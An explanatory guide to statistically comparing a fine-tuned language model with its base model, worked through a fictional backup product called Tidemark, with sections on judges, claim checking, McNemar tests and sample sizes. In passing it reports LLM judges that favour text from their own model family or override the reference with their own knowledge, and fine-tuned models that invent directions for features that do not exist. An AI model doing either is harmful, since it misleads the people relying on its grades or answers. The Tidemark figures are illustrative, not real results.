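Training on the annotators' questions didn't help, while training on synthetic ones seems to have helped a little. Llama-3 learned about as well from its own text as from GPT-4o's. The researchers suggest that a model learns more reliably from text it finds predictable, which fits Thinking Machines' finding that training a model on its own answers preserved its chat abilities best. But only the last model produced significantly more acceptable responses than the original Llama-3 (91 against 75, counting justified refusals). It also invented fewer facts (6 against 13), but that difference could be due to chance.

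### What counted as an invented fact

The figures in the first column count answers, not facts, so an answer with five invented details counts once. Three linguistics PhD students labelled each answer independently. Each answer got the label that most of them chose, or the most serious label if all three disagreed, which happened for only about three of the 700 answers.

The reviewers' instructions defined a hallucination as information that doesn't come from the passage in the prompt. In one example, a customer asked whether the television had an antenna output and the standard holes for wall mounting. An answer of yes to both counted as a hallucination because the passage didn't mention the holes, even though the television may well have them.

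That rule makes sense for a model that is supposed to rely on the passage, but it would produce wrong grades for a closed-book model. A correct "yes" to the question about interrupted uploads, which the 40 passages don't cover, would count as invented. The company needs to grade answers to such questions against the product itself.

### Lower scores with retrieved passages

Barnett and colleagues had a Mistral model rate each answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy and completeness, and they averaged ten ratings. Their fine-tuned models mostly did worse than their base models when given retrieved passages. They first saw this problem with customer inquiries at a telecommunications company, then repeated the experiment on public datasets. In the worst case, completeness fell from 4.55 to 2.35, a much larger drop than in accuracy.

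Part of this may reflect a change in style. If the training answers were short, the fine-tuned models would have learned to answer briefly, and a judge looking for comprehensive answers would mark them down. Averaging ten ratings reduces random variation but does not remove a consistent preference for longer answers. The accuracy rating also depended on relevance and supporting evidence, not only on whether the answer was true.

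### Exact match

Exact match accepts an answer only if it is the same as a reference answer, usually ignoring capitals and punctuation. It rarely accepts a wrong answer but rejects many right ones. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared it with human verdicts on 141 answers to general questions. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. A looser rule, which accepts any answer that contains the reference, rejected 19 correct answers but accepted two wrong ones.

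Exact match can miss a much larger share of correct answers. In *Inside-Out*, 669 answers passed exact match, while an LLM judge accepted another 2,887. The researchers checked 135 of these by hand and found 129 correct, so exact match had probably missed about four-fifths of the correct answers.

Exact match can also make fine-tuning look better than it is. A model trained on short answers will output "30 days", while its base model might output "Tidemark keeps them for thirty days". Both are right, but only the short answer passes. The looser rule would accept a wrong answer such as "It used to be 30 days and is now 60". A script that searches for a figure or a command name is still a useful first check, as long as something else evaluates the whole answer.

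### An LLM judge with a reference answer

An LLM judge receives the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and decides whether the two answers agree. The judge's reliability depends on the task. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports 98% to 100% agreement with a human grader on three types of factual question. In *ListQA* (2026), where the answers were lists, the judge agreed with people on 92.8% of 3,313 items. In *Climate Finance Bench* (2025), agreement was 83.9% when incomplete answers counted as correct and 68.7% when they didn't. Tidemark's makers should therefore write down what a complete answer must contain before grading starts.

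When a judge has a good reference answer, its most common mistake is to reject a correct answer. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) gives the full breakdown for GPT-4o's answers to legal questions:

| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge agreed with the human graders on 88.3% of answers. But it rejected 15% of the correct answers and accepted only 3% of the wrong ones, so it put GPT-4o's accuracy at 62.1%, while the human graders put it at 72.0%. It tended to reject answers that were right but not specific enough.

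Incomplete references cause the same problem. Feng and colleagues found 26 answers that were right but that a dataset's reference answers marked as wrong. Judges given only the references scored these answers about 0.3 out of 1 on average, while judges also given retrieved facts scored them 0.65 to 0.78. The researchers' own grader accepts an answer that matches the reference and otherwise checks it against a factual note. It retrieves the evidence for the note using only the question, so a persuasive wrong answer can't affect what it finds. In a test on new answers, this grader was much less likely than a simple correct-or-incorrect judge to reject right answers, but somewhat more likely to accept wrong ones. For Tidemark, the simplest version would be to give the judge the relevant passage as well as the reference answer.

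A more serious problem arises when the reference contradicts what the judge has learned. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced reference answers with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade against them. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. With plausible replacements, it fell from 99.1% to 77.1%. The judges often rejected answers that matched the reference they had been given. More detailed instructions and worked examples didn't solve the problem. Newer models did better, and GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset.

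This could reverse the result on the fact that Tidemark's makers want to change. A judge that has learned the old retention period might reject "30 days" and accept "60 days", giving the base model the better score. *Task Matters* (2025) also found that GPT-4o relied on its own knowledge when grading, and suggests that newer models may be no better. But its evidence about newer models doesn't come from grading, so the GPT-5 result is the better guide. The company can test its judge by having it grade a few invented answers, some with the old figure and some with the new one.

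Judges can also favour models trained on the judges' own text. In *Preference Leakage* (2025), Li, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned small models on 30,000 responses from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3, then used the same three models as judges. The bias was strong in comparisons involving Gemini and almost absent between GPT-4o and Llama. It was worst on subjective questions, so a reference answer should limit it. Still, if a model rewrites Tidemark's documentation for training, a different developer's model is a safer judge.

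### Checking each claim against the manual

A long answer can be partly right, so a single verdict doesn't suit it. Claim checking grades each statement separately, and Becker and colleagues used it on their models' answers. Lewis and colleagues used FactScore, an automated method that splits an answer into sentences, then has a language model break each sentence into claims and check them. The score is the share of claims that the documentation supports.

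Formatting can cause errors in this process. One answer in the television study gave five numbered steps for getting remote support. FactScore split it into 19 claims, including that the contact centre's number is 1 and that the PIN is 5, and marked at least seven of them false. When Lewis and colleagues skipped the sentence-splitting step, the same answer produced eight sensible claims. The original procedure penalised GPT-4o and the model trained on its text because they used the most lists. A team comparing two models could easily mistake this effect of layout for a difference in accuracy.

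Splitting ordinary prose into claims usually works. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a hand check of 410 claims, in which one misrepresented the original answer and another 13 made no sense on their own, as "it lasts 30 days" would without the sentence before it.

Checking the claims can introduce other errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that checkers sometimes accepted a claim when the evidence supported only part of it, and sometimes relied on outdated evidence. For example, a checker might approve "Tidemark 5 keeps deleted files for 60 days" based on a passage about version 4.

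The score also depends on how finely the method divides an answer into claims. The method gives every claim the same weight, a problem that *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) addresses. An answer with nine true claims about backups and the wrong retention period would score 90%, and one that left out the period could score 100%. Tidemark's makers should therefore list the facts that each answer must contain and check that they are there, as well as checking that the rest of the answer is true.

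### Human review

Researchers usually test automatic graders against human ones, but people also disagree with each other, especially when they have many categories to choose from. The three reviewers in the television study all chose the same label, out of eight, for only 63% of the answers. When choosing only between right and wrong, two human raters in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) agreed 95.7% of the time. The LLM judge in that study agreed with one of them 90.2% of the time and with the other 86.0%.

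Even a right-or-wrong decision can be difficult if reviewers have to look up the facts themselves. Feng and colleagues' two annotators disagreed on 44 of 400 answers, and a third person settled the disagreements. Tidemark's reviewers should have the documentation and the reference answer in front of them, and they shouldn't know which model wrote each answer.

### How grading errors distort a comparison

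Knowing how often a judge makes each kind of mistake makes it possible to estimate the true accuracy. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use this formula:

true accuracy = (share marked correct + r − 1) / (a + r − 1)

Here, a is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and r is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Suppose the judge marks 70% of a model's answers correct and accepts 95% of the right ones. If it rejects 90% of the wrong ones, the true accuracy is (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1), or about 70.6%. If it rejects only 80% of them, the true accuracy is 0.50 / 0.75, or 66.7%.

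Both values of r could apply in the same test. The base model's wrong answers might be vague and easy to reject, while the fine-tuned model may have learned to give wrong answers in the crisp style of the documentation. The judge could then give both models 70% even though the fine-tuned model is four points worse.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a severe example of this. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. Two LLM judges scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower, largely because they were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates increased the apparent deficit to 33 and 22 points. With error rates measured separately for each model, one correction method put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead. These judges were very poor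 at grading the biology answers, so a judge with a clear reference answer should do far better. But smaller errors of the same kind can occur whenever two models write differently, and fine-tuning usually changes how a model writes. Tidemark's makers therefore need to check the judge's grades by hand on answers from both models.

A small check gives only rough error rates. If a reviewer finds 30 wrong answers in a sample, the judge's r is 90% if it rejected 27 of them and 80% if it rejected 24. Those three answers account for the entire four-point difference in the example. Lee, Zeng and colleagues calculate that, for a fairly weak judge, it takes about 200 hand-graded answers to get a 95% confidence interval less than ten points wide, even with unlimited judged answers. They also tested seven recent judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses. None was accurate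 enough for corrected scores to be more precise than human grading alone with the same amount of human work.

With a few hundred short answers, Tidemark's makers may as well have people grade them all. An LLM judge becomes more useful when the company wants to ask every question in ten wordings or retest the model after each epoch.

### Consistency

Some problems don't show up in a single answer. To measure paraphrase consistency, a tester asks for the same fact in several wordings and compares every pair of answers:

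consistency = pairs of answers that agree / all pairs

Five wordings of a question give ten pairs of answers. If three answers are "30 days" and two are "60 days", there are three agreeing pairs among the first group and one in the second, so four of the ten pairs agree and the score is 0.4. The tester should compare answers by meaning, so that "thirty days" agrees with "30 days". All the wordings must mean the same thing and refer to the same version of the product. To separate the effect of wording from that of chance, the tester can first use greedy answers, which involve no random sampling, and then sample one wording repeatedly as a separate test.

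Five answers of "60 days" would score 1.0 for consistency, although all of them are wrong. In the Tidemark example, the base model might give those five answers, while the fine-tuned model scores 0.4 with three correct answers. The fine-tuning would look like a failure if it were judged on consistency alone.

Semantic entropy has the same limitation. Lewis and colleagues describe this measure, which Farquhar and colleagues used to detect hallucinations in a 2024 *Nature* paper, as one that groups a model's answers by meaning and measures how uncertain it is between the groups. In its simplest form, with p as the share of answers in each group, it is

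entropy = − Σ p ln p

If three answers are "30 days" and two are "60 days", the entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or about 0.67. It is zero for five identical answers, whether they are right or wrong.

Such measures need no reference answers, so the company could run them on thousands of real customer questions and send a person the questions whose answers vary most. They are good at finding facts for which the model's answers alternate between the old and new values. But fine-tuning can also turn varied guesses into one consistent wrong answer, which these measures would miss. Lewis and colleagues report that grouping the answers by meaning also takes a lot of computing.

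### Refusals

Automatic scoring works badly on refusals, which are neither right answers nor invented facts. The television model correctly replied that the passage didn't explain how to turn the set on by voice. That reply scored 50% on FactScore but would have scored 100% under the scoring Becker and colleagues used. One of Feng and colleagues' comparisons was statistically significant only if 32 refusals counted as failures.

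Lewis and colleagues avoided this by using two separate labels for refusals, one for when the passage contained the answer and one for when it didn't. Some replies were still hard to grade. When asked whether the television supported the HDR 10 picture standard, a model answered, "No, this document does not mention HDR 10". This amounts to "I don't know", but a customer would read it as "no", so the reviewers' guide classed it as an error.

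Recall is the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines, and precision is the share of its refusals that are justified. Becker and colleagues measured both on questions in which random nouns had been replaced with things that don't exist, mixed with an equal number of ordinary questions. The model trained on the original answers had a recall of 50.7% and a precision of 67.7%. The model trained with Recall Rewrite had a recall of 79.1% and a precision of 62.6%, so it declined many more of the unanswerable questions but also more of the ordinary ones.

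Tidemark's makers should report right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately for each model, and split the refusals by whether the question had an answer. Suppose one model gets 60 of 100 answerable questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30, while another gets 65 right and 35 wrong. The second has higher accuracy but gives customers 3.5 times as many wrong answers.

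## Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base: a worked example

Tidemark's makers need questions that can reveal both gains and losses, and a way to tell whether either is due to chance. The test below has 120 questions. Tidemark and the test results are fictional, but a real team would do the same calculations.

### The questions

| Group | Number | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented facts, value unchanged | 32 | The app shows T-41. What's wrong? | The disk is full |
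| Documented facts, value changed | 8 | I'm on Tidemark 5. How long do I have to recover a folder I deleted today? | 30 days |
| Tidemark facts absent from the passages | 40 | What happens to a half-finished upload if my connection drops? | It resumes |
| Related products | 20 | How long does a named competitor keep deleted files? | The competitor's own figure |
| Features that don't exist | 20 | How do I back up to tape? | Tidemark has no tape support |

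The first 40 questions cover one fact from each passage, in wordings that don't appear in the training data. Eight of those facts have changed since the base model learned about Tidemark. Support staff write the next 60 questions from what they know to be true, and keep all of them whether or not the base model can answer. The last 20 test whether a model makes up answers, so the team scores them separately from the 100 answerable questions.

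The examples avoid a plain yes or no where possible, because guessing creates false gains and losses. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, point out that if two models both guess at random on yes/no questions, a quarter of the answers will go from right to wrong. They estimate the share of answers lost through guessing alone as

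chance losses = (1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

where k is the number of options. On a yes/no test where accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, that is 0.20 × 0.30, or 6% of all the questions.

The team should write the test before preparing any training data, then keep the questions from the people or models that write that data. Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026), in *MemToC*, a study of models whose memory disagrees with a tool's output, kept all questions that share an underlying fact together in either the training set or the test set. Tidemark needs a different rule for each group of facts. The documented facts must appear in the training data, so only the test wordings have to be kept out of it, but the undocumented facts must be left out entirely.

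Generated text can easily break that second rule. A model asked to expand a passage on uploads may add, from its own knowledge, that Tidemark resumes interrupted uploads. The fine-tuned model would then have been trained on the answer to a question meant to measure forgetting. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) excluded the examples, labels, descriptions and scores of their held-out tasks from everything they used to guide data generation. Tidemark's makers can do the same, then search the finished training set for each of the 60 undocumented facts.

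### Three contestants under the same conditions

The team compares the base model, the fine-tuned model, and the base model with all 40 passages in its prompt. Without the third, the team can't tell whether fine-tuning was worth doing. *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026) compares base and fine-tuned models on the same 100 legal questions, testing each model under three retrieval conditions. This also shows whether fine-tuning still helps once the model has the documents.

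All three systems should get the same questions, system prompt, sampling settings and grader, because small differences in procedure can outweigh the effect of training. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) reports that changing only the rule that extracts the final answer from a model's output raised one model's score on a maths test from 23% to 57%, even though the text of its answers was identical.

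Fine-tuning teaches a format, so unreadable answers can distort the comparison with the base model. In the legal study, the software couldn't read 26% of the 2-billion-parameter base model's answers to exams in Bangla, compared with 0.2% of the fine-tuned model's. Some of any improvement in accuracy would therefore come from more readable answers. A team that wants to know what the model learned besides the format should tell the base model exactly what format to use and count unreadable answers separately.

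The test should use the sampling temperature customers will get. At temperature zero, each model always gives its most probable answer. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this changes what the test measures. For example, if the fine-tuned model gives "30 days" a probability of 55% and "60 days" 40%, it will answer correctly every time in a test at temperature zero, while two in five customers get the old figure.

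A model's reasoning setting can also affect the test results. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Jerry Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice, varying how much of it was harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers to questions about self-interest and harmful requests looked normal until 90% of the training data was harmful, but with reasoning off, they shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. Kaplan measured behaviour, not factual accuracy, but a company that tests with reasoning on and later turns it off to save money will be running a configuration it never tested.

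The prompt should also let the model say that it doesn't know, if the real assistant is allowed to. Varlamov and colleagues required a best guess in their main test because some models otherwise declined to answer so often that few questions remained in certain categories. Requiring a guess suits a test of stored facts, but it would force every model to invent an answer to the tape question.

### Gained and lost answers

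On the 100 answerable questions, the base model gets 62 right and the fine-tuned model 68. An improvement of six points looks modest but welcome. To see whether it could be chance, the team compares the two models question by question:

| | Fine-tuned: right | Fine-tuned: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base: right | 50 | 12 lost |
| Base: wrong | 18 gained | 20 |

The standard test for such a table is McNemar's. It ignores the 70 questions on which the models did equally well or badly, because those don't favour either model. If training had no overall effect on accuracy, each of the other 30 would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like 30 tosses of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed:

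p = 2 × [C(30, 0) + C(30, 1) + … + C(30, 12)] / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.36

C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose k losses out of 30, and the factor of 2 allows for an uneven split in either direction. If accuracy were unchanged, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 12 would occur in more than a third of tests. From this result, the team might conclude that fine-tuning did very little.

Splitting the questions by whether the passages cover them gives a different picture.

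| Questions | Base right | Fine-tuned right | Gained | Lost | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 62 | 68 | 18 | 12 | 0.36 |
| 40 documented | 10 | 27 | 18 | 1 | 0.00008 |
| 60 undocumented | 52 | 41 | 0 | 11 | 0.001 |

During fine-tuning, the model learned a good deal of the documentation and forgot about a fifth of what it had known beyond it. Neither effect is likely to be due to chance. Both are hard to see in the total because the gains in one group nearly cancel the losses in the other.

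This kind of cancelling is common in real tests. Cho and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on 256 medical exam questions, then retested it on four other tasks, including science questions and arithmetic. On average, 3.56% of the answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right, so accuracy rose by 0.05 percentage points. Singh collected 1,707 public comparisons between a compressed model and its original. In 145 of them, the two models had the same score, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

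Harmon and colleagues argue that facts shouldn't be averaged, since remembering one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. Similarly, a Tidemark customer with a stalled upload isn't helped by the model's new knowledge of error codes.

The total also depends on an arbitrary choice, the 40 to 60 mix of questions. Accuracy rose by 42.5 points on documented facts and fell by 18.3 on undocumented ones. If a share w of customers' questions concern documented facts, the fine-tuned model answers more of them correctly overall when

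42.5 × w > 18.3 × (1 − w)

which means when w is above about 30%. The company can estimate w from its support tickets. It can't get it from the test.

The team has to choose the groups before it sees any results, because with enough ways of dividing 100 questions, some group will look significant by luck. Even with groups fixed in advance, each additional test adds another chance of a false positive. Holm's method corrects for this by multiplying the smallest of, say, five p-values by 5, the next smallest by 4, and so on, without letting any corrected value drop below the one before it. The legal study applied it across 36 comparisons. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that does paired comparisons with this correction.

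One objection to the exact McNemar test is that it's too cautious. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found that when the test was set to a 5% false-alarm rate, the actual rate rarely exceeded 3%, even with 100 pairs. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. With seven losses and one gain, the exact test gives 0.070 and the mid-p test 0.039, so the choice of test can decide whether a result counts as significant. It doesn't change which Tidemark results are significant. The mid-p values are 0.28 for the total, 0.00004 for the documented group and 0.0005 for the undocumented one.

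### The selection trap

Tidemark's support staff kept all 60 undocumented questions, including the eight that the base model got wrong. A set limited to questions the base model got right will show forgetting even if nothing has changed. Many teams would leave out the eight, reasoning that a model can't forget what it never knew.

Suppose a team starts with 100 candidate questions. The base model always answers 40 of them correctly, answers another 40 correctly half the time, and never answers the last 20 correctly. The team runs the model once, gets about 60 right answers, and keeps those 60 questions. When the team asks the same model those questions again, it answers the 40 reliable ones correctly but only about 10 of the other 20. The score drops from 60 out of 60 to about 50 out of 60 without any training.

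If a team removes every question the base model got wrong, random variation can only produce losses. In an unselected set, it produces gains as well as losses, and McNemar's test allows for that.

The remedy is to run the base model again and compare the fine-tuned model with that second run. On Tidemark's 52 selected questions, the second run gets 49 right and the fine-tuned model 41. Only the second base run got nine of the questions right, and only the fine-tuned model got one right, which gives p = 0.02. The evidence of forgetting holds up, but it's weaker than a count of 11 losses and no gains suggests. The base model also missed two of the 11 "lost" questions on its second run.

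Some models vary much more between runs than others. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) reports two runs of the same models on the same questions, in which 5.4% of the 4,116 results changed. None changed for Gemini 3.7 Flash, while nearly 11% did for DeepSeek V4 Flash. At the average rate, about three results in a 60-question test would change without any fine-tuning. At DeepSeek's rate, six or seven would. Jerry Kaplan calls comparing two runs of one model a null test, and recommends doing it before blaming any change on training.

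Choosing questions that the base model got *wrong* creates the opposite illusion, making fine-tuning look more helpful than it is. For the medical part of FineTuneBench, Wu and colleagues kept only the guidelines that a model didn't already follow when asked. Some of those wrong answers may have been due to chance, and the unchanged model would have got a few right on a second try. Tidemark's eight changed facts carry less of this risk because the team chose them by comparing old and new documentation, without looking at the model's answers.

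Asking each question many times before selecting it, as SliCK does, makes the trap much smaller, but training can still change answers for reasons unrelated to new facts. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, the model trained only on familiar facts still missed about 4% of the held-out familiar facts. The model trained on both familiar and new facts lost 22 points, so the new facts account for only about 18 of them. Tidemark could build the same control by training a copy of the model on questions it already answers well, for the same number of steps.

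### Repeated training runs

The second base run shows how much answers vary, but not how much training varies. A number called the seed controls the random parts of fine-tuning, such as the order of the examples, so two training runs with the same data and settings but different seeds produce two different models.

Fine-tuning runs that differ only in their seed can give very different results. In one of Cho and colleagues' experiments, a 1.7-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned on 1,024 examples of a Chinese-language task, with two seeds at each of five learning rates. At one learning rate, the average gain was 3.3 points with a standard error of 5.1. With only two runs, this means one model improved by about eight points and the other got about two points worse. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of models that differed only in their seed. Statistically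 significant differences appeared more often than expected by chance on one benchmark and less often on another.

If Tidemark only wants to decide whether to release one particular model, testing that model is enough. If it wants to know whether its recipe causes forgetting, perhaps because it will repeat the recipe at every release, it should train at least three models with different seeds and report the losses for each. Losses of 11, 10 and 12 out of 60 would show that the recipe causes forgetting, while losses of 11, 2 and 3 would suggest an unlucky run.

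If the team trains several models and releases the one that scores best, its score will be partly due to luck. The team should choose the model using one set of questions and report its result on another.

### Ten wordings of one fact

Asking about each documented fact in ten wordings gives 400 answers instead of 40, but not ten times the evidence. If the model has learned that T-41 means a full disk, it will probably answer most of the ten correctly, and if it hasn't, it will miss most of them.

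Counting the answers as independent can make a difference that could easily be due to chance look statistically significant. Suppose a model gains seven facts and loses three after fine-tuning, which gives p = 0.34 on McNemar's test. If the team asks about each fact in five wordings, and the model answers all five the same way, the counts become 35 gained and 15 lost. The same test now gives p = 0.007, although the extra answers add no evidence about whether training helped.

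Jerry Kaplan used six paraphrases of most questions and treated each set of six as a single unit. Tidemark can do this by working out, for each fact, the share of wordings the fine-tuned model got right minus the share the base model got right. It then has 40 differences, and the standard error of their average is

standard error = √(variance of the 40 differences / 40)

The same care applies to questions about different facts from one passage, or about a single competitor. When Miller corrected for related questions on three public benchmarks, the standard errors grew by 10% on one and tripled on another.

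The extra wordings still make each fact's score more precise and show which facts the model can produce only when the question is worded a certain way. To keep the main test simple, the team can choose one wording per fact in advance for the McNemar table and use the others for diagnosis.

### How sure, and how many questions

A p-value doesn't tell the company how large a loss might be. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) gives a formula for a 95% confidence interval that uses only the gained and lost answers:

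change = (gained − lost) / n

standard error = √(gained + lost − (gained − lost)² / n) / n

interval = change ± 1.96 × standard error

For the undocumented group, the change is −11/60, or −18.3 points. The standard error is √(11 − 121/60)/60, or 5.0 points, which gives an interval from −28 to −9. For the documented group, the change is +42.5 points, with an interval from 26 to 59. For all 100 questions, the change is +6 points, with an interval from −5 to 17, so the overall result is compatible with a small decline or a large improvement.

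Formulas like this one rely on a large sample. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated small tests and found that the usual intervals are too narrow. For a single model's score on 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The problem is most obvious when a rate is near 0% or 100%. If the fine-tuned model invents nothing in 20 questions about missing features, the usual formula gives an invention rate of 0% with no uncertainty. The Wilson interval, which the paper recommends for a single score, runs from 0% to 16%. The fine-tuned model lost 11 of the 52 answers the base model had right, and the Wilson interval for that rate runs from 12% to 34%. For paired comparisons, the paper recommends a Bayesian method and supplies the code.

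The documented group arguably needs less allowance for chance than the others. Wang distinguishes between noise from variation in a model's answers and noise from the choice of questions. Tidemark's 40 documented questions cover every passage, so chance has little effect on which facts are tested, though it has some effect on how the questions are worded. The 60 undocumented questions are a sample of everything the model knew about backup software, and a different 60 could have given a different loss.

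Before writing the questions, the team should work out how many it needs. With no gains at all, the exact McNemar test needs six losses to reach p < 0.05, since five give 0.06. That leads to these minimum sizes for an 80% chance of detecting a loss:

| True share of answers lost | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 39 |
| 10% | 78 |
| 5% | 157 |
| 2% | 394 |

Tidemark's 60 questions should therefore detect a loss of about 13% or more. The test needs more questions if the model gains some correct answers while losing others. If it loses 15% and gains 5%, for a net loss of 10 points, Miller's sample-size formula gives about 150 questions. Differences between good models are often much smaller than 10 points. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes a typical comparison in which 500 questions would detect a real improvement only a quarter of the time, and 2,000 nearly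 80% of the time.

If Tidemark's staff can't think of 157 undocumented facts, they can still detect smaller differences by sampling several answers to each question and averaging the scores. In an example from Miller with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Wang found that variation between answers to the same question usually adds more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does, so sampling more answers is often the easiest improvement.

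A test that detects no loss hasn't shown that there is none. If the fine-tuned model had lost three of the 60 answers, McNemar's test would have given p = 0.25, but the true loss could still be well over 10%. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none had stated in advance how small a difference would count as equal. To support such a claim, a team declares a margin and then checks that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside it. The number of questions this takes depends on how often the two models disagree:

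n = (2.49)² × share of answers that change / margin²

With a margin of five points, the test needs about 124 questions if 5% of answers change and about 495 if 20% do. Both figures are minimums because they assume that the true difference is zero. A small company may well decide that it can't prove its model is undamaged, and instead report how large the damage could be.

### Reading the pattern

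The table shows the full results for the three systems. In the last row, an answer is correct if it tells the customer that the feature doesn't exist.

| | Base | Fine-tuned | Base with passages in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented, unchanged (32) | 10 | 23 | 31 |
| Documented, changed (8) | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Undocumented Tidemark facts (40) | 34 | 25 | 33 |
| Related products (20) | 18 | 16 | 18 |
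| Features that don't exist (20) | 16 | 7 | 18 |

The fine-tuned model gets 13 documented facts wrong, and the fix depends on the cause. To find the cause, the team asks about each one again in the exact wording used for training, then several times in other wordings.

| What the team sees | Likely problem | Change to try in retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong even in the trained wording | Fact not learned | More passes, or more examples of that fact |
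| Right in the trained wording, wrong in others | Fact tied to its wording | Many varied examples |
| Old and new values alternate | Knowledge conflict | Varied examples that name the version |
| Undocumented answer right in both base runs, wrong after training | Forgetting | Lower learning rate, familiar facts in the data, or self-distillation |
| Directions for a feature the base model knew was missing | Invention | Examples that deny missing features |

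Suppose three of the 13 fail in the trained wording, and five pass in that wording but fail in others. Another four are changed facts, for which the fine-tuned model sometimes gives the old value and sometimes the new one. The last is the one documented answer that the base model got right. More passes through the same data might help with the first three, but more varied text is more likely to help with the other nine that the base model didn't know.

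If the fine-tuned model answers a question about uploads incorrectly, the team needs to try other prompts before concluding that the model has lost the fact, since some facts that seem lost can still be recovered this way. If the model now declines to answer, the team can ask for its best guess. The team can also put a few example questions and answers in the prompt. If the model then gives the right answer, changing the prompt may be enough.

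The model lost 9 of its 34 correct answers about Tidemark and 2 of its 18 about competing products. Interference between similar facts would produce this pattern, but chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 18% of the time. It's worth writing more questions of both kinds to see whether the difference holds.

Invented instructions may be the most serious problem here. The fine-tuned model gave directions for 13 of the 20 missing features, against 4 for the base model. Only the fine-tuned model gave directions for ten of the features, and only the base model did for one (p = 0.01). Fine-tuning often makes a model less likely to decline to answer. Varlamov and colleagues tried to make models better at resolving conflicts with a tool, using 20 combinations of model and method that included prompting as well as fine-tuning. In 19 of them, the model became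 less likely to abstain when the tool failed or the question had no answer. After supervised fine-tuning, one Mistral model's rate of abstaining when the tool returned an error fell from 74% to 16%.

### Release, retrain or retrieve

Tidemark's makers shouldn't release this model. It answers questions about documented facts better than the base model does, but the base model does better than both when the passages are in its prompt. On the 40 questions about documented facts, the base model with the passages got 12 right that the fine-tuned model got wrong, and the reverse happened once (p = 0.003). On the 60 questions the documents don't cover, the counts were 11 and one (p = 0.006). After Holm's correction for all five comparisons (these two, and the fine-tuned model against the base model on three groups of questions), the largest p-value is 0.013.

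To justify release, the fine-tuned model would have to come close to the third system in the comparison on documented facts, keep its losses on undocumented ones within a margin the company set beforehand, and invent no more features than the base model. It would also need some advantage over a longer prompt, such as running on a customer's own computer.

A single score that combines learning and forgetting can help rank several candidates, but it depends on how heavily lost answers are weighted. *InstructReplay* subtracts the average decline on five general benchmarks from the share of new facts learned. It counts any benchmark that improved as zero, so a gain in maths can't cancel a loss in coding. It also reports the largest single decline and tests how far the weight on forgetting can change before the paper's conclusions change. For a support assistant, losing a correct answer may well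 be worse than failing to gain one, since customers had been relying on it.

If the prompt has to stay short, the company should retrain the model, adjusting the learning rate first. In Cho and colleagues' Chinese-language task, the lowest rate they tried gave the largest gain, 12 points, and the model kept 97% of its correct answers on other tasks. The highest rate, a hundred times larger, made the model worse at the new task, and it kept only 33%. The company could also mix in familiar questions, but it should add them to the new examples rather than replace any. When Cho and colleagues replaced 59 of 256 medical examples with answers the original model had generated, the worst loss on another task shrank from 1.6 points to 0.7, but the medical gain also fell, from 1.2 points to 0.5.

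The team needs to include some new questions when it tests the retrained model. By then it will have studied the 13 failures and written training examples to fix them, so if the model does better on those 13 questions, it will be hard to tell whether it has improved more generally or only learned those answers.
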